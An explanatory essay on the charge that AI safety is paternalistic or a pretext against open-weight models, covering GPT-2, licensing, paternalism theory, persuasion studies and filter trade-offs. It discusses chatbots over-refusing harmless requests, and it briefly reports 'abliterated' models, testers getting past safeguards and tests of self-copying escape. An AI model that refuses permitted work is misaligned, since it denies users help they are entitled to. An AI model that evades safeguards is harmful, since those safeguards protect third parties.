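# The Criticism of AI Safety as Paternalism and as a Cover for Restricting Open-Source Models

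## What the critics claim and the terms they use

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It ranges from the rules that make a chatbot turn down certain requests to proposals that governments decide who may build the largest models. Its critics include programmers, academics, investors, politicians and civil-liberties writers, and they object that it takes decisions away from people who ought to make them for themselves. Some of them call this paternalism, which in the strict sense means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for that person's own good. Others see a commercial scheme. Sorted out, the criticism consists of three claims:

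- People who work on AI safety assume that the public is unfit to judge information or to use powerful tools. (Call this the distrust claim.)
- Licensing, a rule that nobody may develop or release a model without prior permission from an authority, would protect the companies already in the lead. (The incumbents claim. An incumbent is a company already established in a market.)
- Companies and their allies use safety arguments as a pretext for holding back models that anyone can download. (The pretext claim.)

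Critics often make the three charges together. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, an article from a Spanish business school, makes all three in a few sentences: opponents of open models implicitly trust only some key people and companies, the licences they propose favour large incumbents, and the rules are therefore hard to distinguish from an attempt by those incumbents to capture as much value as they can. But a rule's effect on startups is, by itself, poor evidence of why it was written, because frightened legislators and a greedy company could write the same rule.

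Each claim can be true while the others are false, because they concern an assumption, an economic effect and a motive. If a chatbot refuses medical questions because its designers think users will misread the answers, the distrust claim is true of that chatbot, even though no law is involved and no competitor is harmed. The incumbents claim would be true if sincere legislators created a licence that only rich companies could afford, even though safety was not a pretext. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, holds a similar view. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he described many views about AI safety as "very genuinely held" but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

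A company could also invoke safety purely to hurt a cheaper rival but fail to get the rule it lobbied for. That would be pretext without protection, and the danger the company cited might still be real. Companies can also have mixed motives. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the American companies now calling for a slower pace have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

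Supporting licensing doesn't require distrusting the public either. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing regime on 16 May 2023. In the same session, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that users "are more capable than we often give them credit for", although he also worried that they would check less as the models improved. Someone can trust the public's judgement and still want a licence for a model that could help a stranger design a pathogen, because the licence guards against the rare user who means harm. A critic can fairly answer that the restriction applies to everyone, but that objection is about the burden of licensing rather than distrust of the public.

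### Two activities under one name

Part of the confusion comes from the word "safety", which covers two different activities. Altman described both in that hearing. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what counted as a harmful request to OpenAI's model, he listed violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content. He didn't think adult content was inherently harmful, but OpenAI couldn't separate the acceptable part from the rest reliably enough, so, he said, "we refuse all of it". These are safeguards in a consumer product, meaning training, filters or rules that make an AI service refuse, soften or redirect a request. When a safeguard blocks a harmless request, the result is called an over-refusal.

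Altman told Hirono that he wanted the licence for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the intellectual range of a human being, and not for what the models of 2023 could do. The tests he had in mind would check, for instance, whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, or help create new biological agents. The licence is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and the case for it rests on forecasts about future systems, whereas anyone can measure over-refusal today by sending a chatbot harmless questions. Over-refusal is very little evidence about whether engineered viruses are a serious worry.

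Critics link the two activities because in both, a few organisations decide what everybody else may access. The link has some basis, since Altman's suggested triggers for a licence included the ability to influence a person's beliefs, which is much more relevant to the claim about distrust than pathogens are.

The two criticisms are also linked because the safeguards on a downloadable model can be removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that third parties make "abliterated" models by taking a model whose parameters are public and removing its tendency to refuse. (Flick thinks the harm outweighs the benefit.) A law against publishing downloadable models would take this option away from people who are annoyed by refusals, which gives them a stake in the policy debate.

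### Open, closed and licensed

A trained model consists largely of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. The terms in the dispute distinguish models by who can obtain their weights.

A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says that people can apply such models to many tasks but generally cannot modify them. An open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" in the strict sense also requires releasing more, including code and information on the training data, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo. In ordinary debate, people use "open source" for both open-weight models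 and those that meet the strict definition.

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to classifying AI systems as either "open" or "closed". They break an AI system into eight components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and the standing instructions a company gives its model, and argue that each can be more or less open. They worry that policymakers who treat openness as a yes-or-no property will be left with only two choices, allowing it or forbidding it. They point out that American officials never came near outlawing open-source software as such, while some AI proposals would in practice have ruled out the open release of some frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. This is because a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer patch the copies or stop anyone misusing them, and so cannot comply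 with a rule that requires either.

At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham illustrated licensing with nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without first getting a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Licensing requires permission beforehand, so a duty to publish test results is not licensing if no authority has to approve them, and neither is a right to sue after harm has occurred.

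Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The usual textbook example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business from 1938 and admitted no new major national carrier in the four decades before deregulation. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, described an AI version in which rules do little for safety but "keep out the little players", since only big companies can carry the burden. Incumbents can also gain without capture, because an honest agency that requires expensive paperwork may shut out small firms just as effectively. Making the paperwork cheaper would fix that problem, but fixing a captured agency requires putting different people in charge.

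### From GPT-2 to November 2026

The dispute over withholding models took shape around GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social-media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version, with 117 million parameters, and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It recognized that others could build such a model, but expected the delay to limit who would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what should follow.

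In May OpenAI called the method "staged release", which meant publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected partners could study the larger versions earlier.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that academic language researchers were largely hostile and that some accused OpenAI of courting publicity. The online magazine The Gradient published both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accused the company of turning away from open source, and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that considering misuse before release is the only sustainable way to make progress.

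When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics can take this as proof that the alarm was overdone, and defenders can answer that the point of going slowly was to find this out before doing anything irreversible. We can't tell from the finding who is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. OpenAI was also judging its own decision, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The delay lasted only months, and OpenAI noted that by August several other organisations had developed the systems to train a full-size model, though none had publicly released one. Some later attempts at staged release didn't last even that long. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service,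 but the weights leaked 12 days later.

No licence and no law figured in the GPT-2 affair, and the ulterior motive that critics suspected was a wish for attention. Suspicion of market protection came later. (Three of the seven people who wrote the February post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to co-found Anthropic, which now faces the pretext claim alongside OpenAI.)

Altman's testimony of May 2023 brought licensing into the argument. He told Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety tests and independent audits. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the law should cover, Altman suggested a threshold. He thought computing power would be the easiest measure and capability the more accurate one. Startups, researchers and open-source developers below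 the threshold could continue under a different framework. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

As Altman described it, this plan would not shut out small companies, but two of his remarks give the critics some support. He said the computing threshold might have to fall as algorithms become more efficient, which could eventually cover developers who started well below it. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to reach the leading edge, Altman saw benefits as well as danger, because a small number is easier to monitor. The large companies also disagreed with one another. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

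After that the argument moved quickly:

- In July 2023 a group of researchers from AI companies and universities discussed licensing in a paper on regulating frontier models.
- In 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reported on the risks of open weights, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with safety duties that, according to Nobel and colleagues, open-weight frontier models could not have met.
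- In January 2025, with DeepSeek's models rivalling American ones, Altman conceded that OpenAI may have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.
- In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan backed open models, and in August OpenAI released one, gpt-oss.
- In July 2026 a public letter on open weights appeared, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.
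- In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a trade: AI companies that want an exemption from antitrust law, so as to cooperate on security, would have to release capable open-weight models on a schedule.
- By early November legal writers were working through the details of restriction, with Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

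### Who the critics are

Open-source developers have the most direct complaint. They want to download a model, change it and run it on their own machines, and a duty to control every copy would end that even if applying for a licence were free.

The academics are harder to sum up. IESE reports that Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, wants many different models for the same reason that a society needs a diverse press. According to The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed*, he worried in 2023 that "doomsday scenarios" were giving arguments to people who want to ban open-source research. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes open-weight models, so his employer also had a commercial interest. Marcus, by contrast, told the senators that they should create an agency, and named regulatory capture as one of the risks.

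The claim about incumbents matters most to venture investors, because the startups they fund would need a licence before releasing a product. But investors don't all draw the same conclusion. Vinod Khosla, a prominent venture capitalist, compares AI development to the Manhattan Project and argues against making it open. IESE's article notes that the comparison would suggest nationalising AI development, but Khosla stops short of asking the government to do that.

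Some American conservatives mainly distrust Washington, while others are more concerned about rivalry with China. Senator Josh Hawley told the 2023 hearing that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch. He proposed letting people who suffer harm sue the companies. This would not require a licence, but it could still frighten a small developer with no legal department. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, worries more that Chinese models have become the default for anyone who wants open weights. It would keep independent risk evaluations before each American release.

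Civil-liberties writers object to requiring permission at all. The libertarian Cato Institute fears a government that can interfere with access to information by favouring one type of model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, leaves open whether model weights count as speech but argues that any licensing regime should carry First Amendment protections either way. A free licence granted within a day would address most of investors' fears about licensing, but an official would still decide what people may publish.

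## Whether AI safety assumes that people cannot judge for themselves

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, gave the distrust claim a history. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, was replying to that month's paper on regulating frontier models. Much of his essay argues that licensing would concentrate power. The part about trust goes back to the eighteenth century, and it runs roughly like this:

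1. For most of history, societies sought safety by keeping dangerous things, such as education and power, in the hands of an elite.
2. The Enlightenment took the opposite risk. It asked what would happen if everyone had schooling and a vote, and over the next few centuries the results were good.
3. Its opponents assumed that ordinary people were unfit for freedom. In the words Howard takes from the French philosopher Joseph de Maistre, "Man in general, if reduced to himself, is too wicked to be free." The results in step 2 refute this.
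4. Elites go on assuming it anyway. Sociologists have documented "elite panic", the tendency of people in authority to expect that the public will behave badly in a disaster and must therefore be controlled.
5. Keeping the most powerful AI models in a few hands makes sense only if ordinary people can't be trusted with them.
6. So the restriction rests on a refuted premise, and we should consider giving everyone the full power of AI.

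Howard doesn't spell out step 5, but his argument needs it to connect the history of distrust to AI policy. He expects some "Bad Guys" but says that most people aren't among them.

Several of these steps have problems. The evidence in step 2 comes from schooling and voting, where the effects of individual mistakes tend to average out. A malicious voter almost never changes the result because millions of other people vote, but other people's good choices don't cancel out the harm done by someone who releases a contagious disease. Howard answers that a public equipped with the same models would find and counter the threats, but this is a prediction that defence will beat attack, and the history of voting rights provides little evidence about that.

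De Maistre's premise is also about wickedness, whereas the distrust claim is about judgement. A decent person can still misread a dosage table, so showing that people are mostly good would not address the worry about their judgement.

Step 5 is the weakest, and Howard's own proposals count against it. He wants governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models themselves. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would harden all such printers against misuse. A hardened printer blocks honest biologists as well as terrorists, and Howard evidently doesn't think this insults biologists. He prefers it because it is a smaller and less invasive job than restricting the world's computers. That's a reasonable argument about how burdensome the controls are, but if a control on printers is compatible with trusting the public, a control on models could be too.

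### What disaster research found

Step 4 relies on a body of sociological research on disasters. Schneier's *Elite Panic* reproduces an interview in which the writer Rebecca Solnit credits the term "elite panic" to Caron Chess and Lee Clarke of Rutgers University. According to Solnit, the leading sociologists of disaster finished their fieldwork with great confidence in human nature and a low opinion of institutional authority.

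Clarke (2002), in *panic*, summarised nearly fifty years of this work for a general audience. People in disasters feel terror, but they rarely lose control or turn on each other. One of his cases is the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. The roughly 1,200 people in the room where the deaths occurred queued at the exits, calmly at first. Some screamed and pushed once the smoke came in, but nobody fought their way out over weaker people. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told him that nearly 700 field studies had found only a very few marginal instances of anything resembling panic.

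Officials nevertheless withhold information because they expect panic. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives didn't tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. Clarke objects partly on practical grounds. When an authority says that everything is under control and it isn't, people stop believing the authority, and they may not believe a true and urgent warning in the next emergency.

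Clarke acknowledges that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical proof that panic is rare, and that soccer stampedes and other cases of uncontrolled flight do happen. Clarke and Chess (2008) describe their argument in *Elites and Panic* as "evocative, not definitive". They distinguish elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves, and give examples of all three, including the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

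This research applies to AI only in part. The studies observed people who were in danger together and wanted to survive, so the finding that crowds are kind in a fire is very weak evidence of how many people would use a weapon if they had one. The research does count against institutions that hide bad news because they think people can't take it, and so against a chatbot that won't tell an adult the survival rate for her cancer. It doesn't count against people who warn the public about AI catastrophe, because they are publicising a danger.

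Howard might answer that these people are the panicking elites Clarke and Chess describe. He does say that the idea of a robot apocalypse can push us into doing "something, anything" to feel safer. But alarm is an overreaction only if the danger is smaller than the alarmed person thinks, and disaster sociology can't establish how dangerous future models will be.

Howard also quotes Solnit in a way that changes her point. He presents her remark that crises are moments of popular power as an explanation of why elites are wrong about the public. In the longer extract in The New Inquiry's *devouring babies raw and tearing up grandmothers with our bare hands*, Solnit says just before this remark that elites have feared urban insurrection since the nineteenth century and that this is "a valid fear". Her example is the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, after which the public turned against one-party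 rule. So in this passage the elites understand the public quite well, and they fear losing power. That would support a claim about the motives of people who restrict AI, but it doesn't show that they underrate anyone's judgement.

### What counts as paternalism

Philosophers identify paternalism by the reason for an interference. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strictly defines it by three conditions, which concern the interference, the lack of consent and the motive. To meet the motive condition, the person interfering must act only because they believe that it will improve the other's welfare, keep it from getting worse, or otherwise promote the other's interests, values or good.

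Two of these conditions are hard to apply to chatbots. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include withholding information that a person has a right to. A patient has that right against her doctor, but it's less obvious that a customer has it against a software company, especially if a rival service or a library will give her the answer. A law that made every service refuse would be a much clearer interference than one company's policy, because it would remove the alternatives.

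The other difficulty is the word "only". A company may refuse to answer a medical question partly for the user's sake and partly because it fears a lawsuit, and on a strict reading that fear means the refusal isn't paternalistic at all. Dworkin acknowledges that the condition may be too strong. It seems more useful to ask whether each reason for a refusal is paternalistic than to judge the refusal as a whole.

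The main rival to a paternalistic reason is the protection of other people. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an earlier paper, starts from the principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* that society may restrict a person's liberty only for self-protection, meaning to prevent harm to others. A ban on drunk driving passes Mill's test. A ban on drinking alone at home fails it, at least for adults, since Mill reversed the presumption for children. (A chatbot often doesn't know which it is talking to.)

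Even people who dislike paternalism usually allow some of it. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, whereas a hard paternalist may stop him anyway. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher associated with the soft view, allowed others to give information or point out faulty reasoning when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, but held that they must then respect a voluntary choice. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) states the soft view as the claim that paternalism is justifiable only if the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary.

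Paternalism can target people's beliefs as well as their actions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in 1991 with the example of a judge who keeps hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from a jury. She doesn't ask the jurors whether they want to hear this evidence, because she thinks they will reach a more accurate verdict without it.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends the practice in some cases. He argues that people are prone to bias but overrate their own reasoning, so each of us sees why others should accept help with their thinking, but few of us accept it ourselves. If that is right, voluntary aids won't reach the people who need them. This is about as close as the philosophical literature comes to openly endorsing the view critics attribute to AI companies, but the argument applies equally to experts and company employees.

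Two objections to epistemic paternalism matter for chatbots. Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that its defenders face a dilemma over whether to justify the interference on the grounds that a more accurate belief makes the person's life go better or that accuracy is valuable in itself. The second objection is that withholding evidence safely requires knowing what else the listener knows. A judge can more or less manage that with twelve jurors who have heard the same trial, but a company can't do it with hundreds of millions of users. For example, if a chatbot leaves out a weak study linking a useful drug to numbness in the hands because most users would make too much of it, a user who has had numb hands for a month ends up with a sound belief about the drug's average safety but misses the explanation for her own symptom.

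None of this makes every omission paternalistic. Anyone who summarises a study leaves things out, and the reader can still go and find them.

### Three refusals

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller she can take on top of her sleeping pill, and it only tells her to see a doctor. If the reason is that she might misread the answer and hurt herself, this is paternalism, and it goes further than soft paternalism allows. A soft paternalist stops a man at a damaged bridge in order to tell him about the damage, but the chatbot withholds the information. Giving her the answer with a clear warning would not interfere with her choice.

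If she has just written that she wants to die, however, there is real doubt about whether her choice is voluntary, and a soft paternalist could justify withholding the number while trying to find out more and steer her towards help. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, argues that current methods treat such cases as a choice between safety and autonomy and leave the responses in between largely unspecified. It warns that overly restrictive responses drive people away or teach them to get around the system, and that uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care.

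Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the strongest case for closing the border to immigrants, and it declines. If its designers were worried that he would come to believe something false, they were being epistemically paternalistic. They might reply that they wanted to protect the thousands of people who would read the argument once he posted it, rather than the man himself. That would usually still be paternalistic, as Dworkin's discussion of cigarettes shows. A ban on making cigarettes restrains the manufacturer, but it is paternalistic because it protects smokers who would have accepted the risk knowingly. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism. Adults who read a political argument are in the same position as the smokers, and keeping it from them for their own good assumes that they would judge it badly.

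The designers have a better defence for a refusal if the man wants 5,000 fake accounts to post the argument while posing as his neighbours. The readers haven't agreed to be deceived about who is talking to them, and refusing to help deceive them doesn't depend on thinking that they are stupid.

The last request is for instructions to make a virus more contagious. Refusing it protects strangers who have not consented to the risk. The person asking might be a very careful virologist, but the chatbot can refuse her without any opinion about her judgement, for the same reason that an airport searches pilots' bags. Such a refusal can still be a bad policy, for example if it blocks so much ordinary biology that vaccine research suffers, but then the complaint is that it is too broad or ineffective rather than paternalistic. Under Mill's principle, preventing harm to others is a legitimate reason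 for a restriction, but not always a sufficient one.

So the claim that AI safety distrusts people's judgment fits the medical refusal well, and it fits most versions of the political refusal. It doesn't fit the refusal about the virus, and licensing proposals are mainly about dangers of that kind.

### One user in a million

Defenders of safeguards can put the point about strangers as a calculation. Suppose a model has a billion users and one in a million of them intends serious harm. Then

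1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 users

have harmful intent. The calculation assumes nothing about the judgement of the other 999,999,000, who could all be wise and kind. Howard's remark that most people are not Bad Guys is true in this example to six nines, and there are still a thousand people to worry about.

This calculation answers the charge of distrust, but it doesn't show that a restriction is justified. It also applies to kitchen knives, which nobody proposes to license. Howard makes a similar point when he says that no one can guarantee that a pen or a computer will never be used for harm. A virus differs from a knife in how much damage one person can do if they succeed, and the calculation leaves that out.

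Most people who would like to start an epidemic couldn't do it even with perfect instructions, because they lack the laboratory, the practical skill or the patience. Some of the others could do it without the model's help. To estimate how many attackers the model adds, we have to multiply again by the share who could succeed with its help, and then by the share of those who would have failed without it. If these shares were one in a hundred and one in ten (made-up figures), the thousand would shrink to one person. If each were ten times smaller, it would take a hundred such populations to produce one attacker. The debate about pathogens is mostly about these two shares, and a person's view of human nature doesn't help much in estimating them.

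A safeguard also restricts everyone, including people with excellent reasons for asking. If it blocks a legitimate question from one in 10,000 of a billion users, 100,000 people go without an answer. That might be justified if it stops a single pandemic, but it would be absurd if it only prevents one phishing email.

The calculation also covers only people who mean harm. A well-meaning hobbyist who thinks his experiment is safe might be dangerous too, and a rule aimed at him rests on doubts about people's judgement. Such distrust usually goes together with paternalism in this debate, but the rule isn't paternalistic if its purpose is to protect his neighbours.

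### How easily people are persuaded

For political arguments, much depends on whether people are easy to mislead. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that they mostly aren't, because people evolved to check what others tell them, and mass persuasion usually fails. In 2023 Mercier, Sacha Altay and Felix Simon made a related argument about AI. They held that fears of AI-generated misinformation were overblown because the internet already contained far more falsehood than people cared to read, so its spread was limited by demand rather than supply. Their article was a commentary on existing research, written before anyone had tested the current models against skilled human persuaders.

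Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since run that test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner, either AI or human, who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

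The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Compared with the non-political chat, ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points and the debaters moved it by 8.3. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed the proposal they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

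The AI models' advantage appears to come from the volume of text they produced. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

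A person who changes her mind after learning 37 new things about a policy isn't necessarily gullible, and she might be right to change it. The more worrying result for Mercier's side is that, whatever vigilance participants had, they seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

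Other results favour the sceptics. When the researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity, relative to the unpolitical chat, as professional fundraisers did, but that advantage had also disappeared at follow-up. The participants were paid to have a long conversation, which few voters would have with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that, for mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, and that limited attention has always made it hard to change opinion on a large scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with an interest in such risks,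 funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

On balance, the experiments show that long conversations persuade people more than Mercier's general account suggests, though most of the effect wears off. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that yet.

It doesn't follow as easily that somebody else should judge on the public's behalf. The AI's advantage was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 at the 25th). The better informed were vulnerable too, which gives little support to the idea of a competent elite protecting a gullible public. Hackenburg and colleagues say that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models. They also point out that those people could tilt a political contest by choosing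 which positions their models argue for. Howard gave nearly the same warning in 2023, writing that whoever controls a powerful model through which people get their information can shape what they believe.

Some safeguards would avoid this problem. Requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI withholds no arguments from anyone, though the limited evidence so far suggests that such labels don't make messages less persuasive. Slowing a political chatbot to human speed removed its advantage over the coached debaters without restricting the opinions it could express. However, a speed limit would also slow the chatbot when it gives people accurate information.

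### What the public wants

Respecting ordinary people's judgement should include respecting their judgement about AI rules. In a Gallup survey of American adults in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This counts against the idea that an elite is imposing safety on a public that doesn't want it. But the question combined AI safety with data security, and someone worried about leaked medical records may not want a chatbot that refuses to discuss medicine.

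Whether people approve of a power in the abstract can also depend on who they imagine using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum on "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without removing any options. Left-leaning respondents generally supported a nudge when the researchers illustrated it with a liberal cause and opposed it when the cause was conservative. Right-leaning respondents did the reverse. Support for AI rules might shift in the same way once people knew which government or company would apply them.

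Even a large, well-informed and stable majority doesn't by itself answer a charge of paternalism made on behalf of everyone else. Dworkin's second condition concerns the consent of the person being interfered with, and the other 80% can't give it for her. Some philosophers would justify paternalism by asking what all of us would agree to, given suitable knowledge and motives. For example, we might accept being made to wear seat belts because we know we tend to discount the future. A poll shows actual agreement among only some people, so it can at most suggest that this hypothetical agreement among everyone is plausible.

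An easier solution for safeguards that protect the user is to make them optional. People who don't want a cautious chatbot could switch the caution off, perhaps after proving that they are adults. The majority would get what it asked for without imposing it on the minority, so its size is no reason to remove the switch. Safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen can't be optional, because the people who most need to be stopped would turn them off. Rules requiring these safeguards have to bind the minority too. In this case the majority is asking for protection from other people, which is an ordinary thing to ask of a government.

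## How chatbot safeguards refuse harmless requests

A company that wants to stop people who are making weapons without interfering with other adults must use a few lines of text to tell the two groups apart. It does this in roughly five steps and can make mistakes at nearly every one.

1. Staff write a policy on what the model should and shouldn't help with. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. Anthropic has a usage policy, as well as a longer statement of Claude's values that it calls a constitution.
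2. People, or other AI models, rate sample answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), which tries to train models out of needless refusals, one model judges whether the reply to a harmless prompt is a refusal, another scores how helpful it is, and the rating is the average of the two.
3. The developer trains the model so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. If raters reward it for turning down requests about bombs, it learns to turn down requests that look like those.
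4. The company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This can make a chatbot more cautious overnight, without retraining.
5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what goes into the model, what comes out, or both. When a classifier flags something, the service can block it or send the request to a weaker or more cautious model.

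*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an example of step 3 going wrong, in which a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. The question contains "kill" and the name of an animal, so a model that has learned to refuse questions about killing may refuse it. Training harder against violent requests can produce more of these errors, because the model has partly learned to recognize dangerous requests by their wording instead of by what makes them dangerous.

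Step 5 can also go wrong because a company deliberately makes a classifier too broad. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, but adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic explained in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that most biology and chemistry requests would for now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred to release the model early with overly broad safeguards rather than later with precise ones.

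Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when this happens. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the two models' safety tests, programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 instead see their request blocked and get a reason, unless they have set up the same rerouting.

### Ninety-five caught, five thousand turned away

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

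100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful requests stopped

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 harmless requests stopped

This filter makes the right decision about 99.5% of the time, but it still stops some 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a tiny error rate affects many people.

Filters of this kind usually give each request a score, and the company chooses the score above which it steps in. It can't reduce both errors by moving this cut-off. The same filter might behave like this at three settings (the figures are invented):

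| Setting | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 20,000 |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 15 more harmful requests and 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 270 harmless requests for each harmful one. Going from the middle setting to the strict one stops only four more harmful requests and 15,000 more harmless ones, or 3,750 for each harmful one.

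Whether 3,750 is too many depends on what the harmful request would have led to. If a needless refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the strict setting is worth it when each extra harmful request it stops would have done more than $3,750 of damage on average. Most phishing emails fail, so a request for one probably falls short of that. But if a request for help with a pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an outbreak that costs a trillion dollars, the expected damage is a million dollars. The strict setting is then worth it, even though nearly every request it stops, including the malicious ones, would have caused no harm. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected damage is only $1,000 and the strict setting is not worth it.

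A company that accepts this many false alarms should therefore explain why the harm it is trying to prevent is severe enough to justify them. The severity of harm from pathogens doesn't justify wrongly refusing requests that involve swear words.

Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model also changes the calculation. If that model answers almost as well, a false alarm might cost the user ten cents instead of a dollar, and the strict setting would break even at $375. This is the best defence of Fable 5's broad classifiers, but rerouting doesn't help a biologist whose problem only the stronger model could solve.

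The 95% also overstates how well the filter works, because people with bad intentions try again. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards with single questions. After about two more days, they could get it through some steps of longer attacks, though they couldn't reliably complete whole ones. In Anthropic's test on simple hacking tasks, an automated attacker completed 57% of them on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5, so the new safeguards seem to make attacks take much more work. But a chemistry teacher with a question about toxins will probably give up rather than spend two days getting around a filter.

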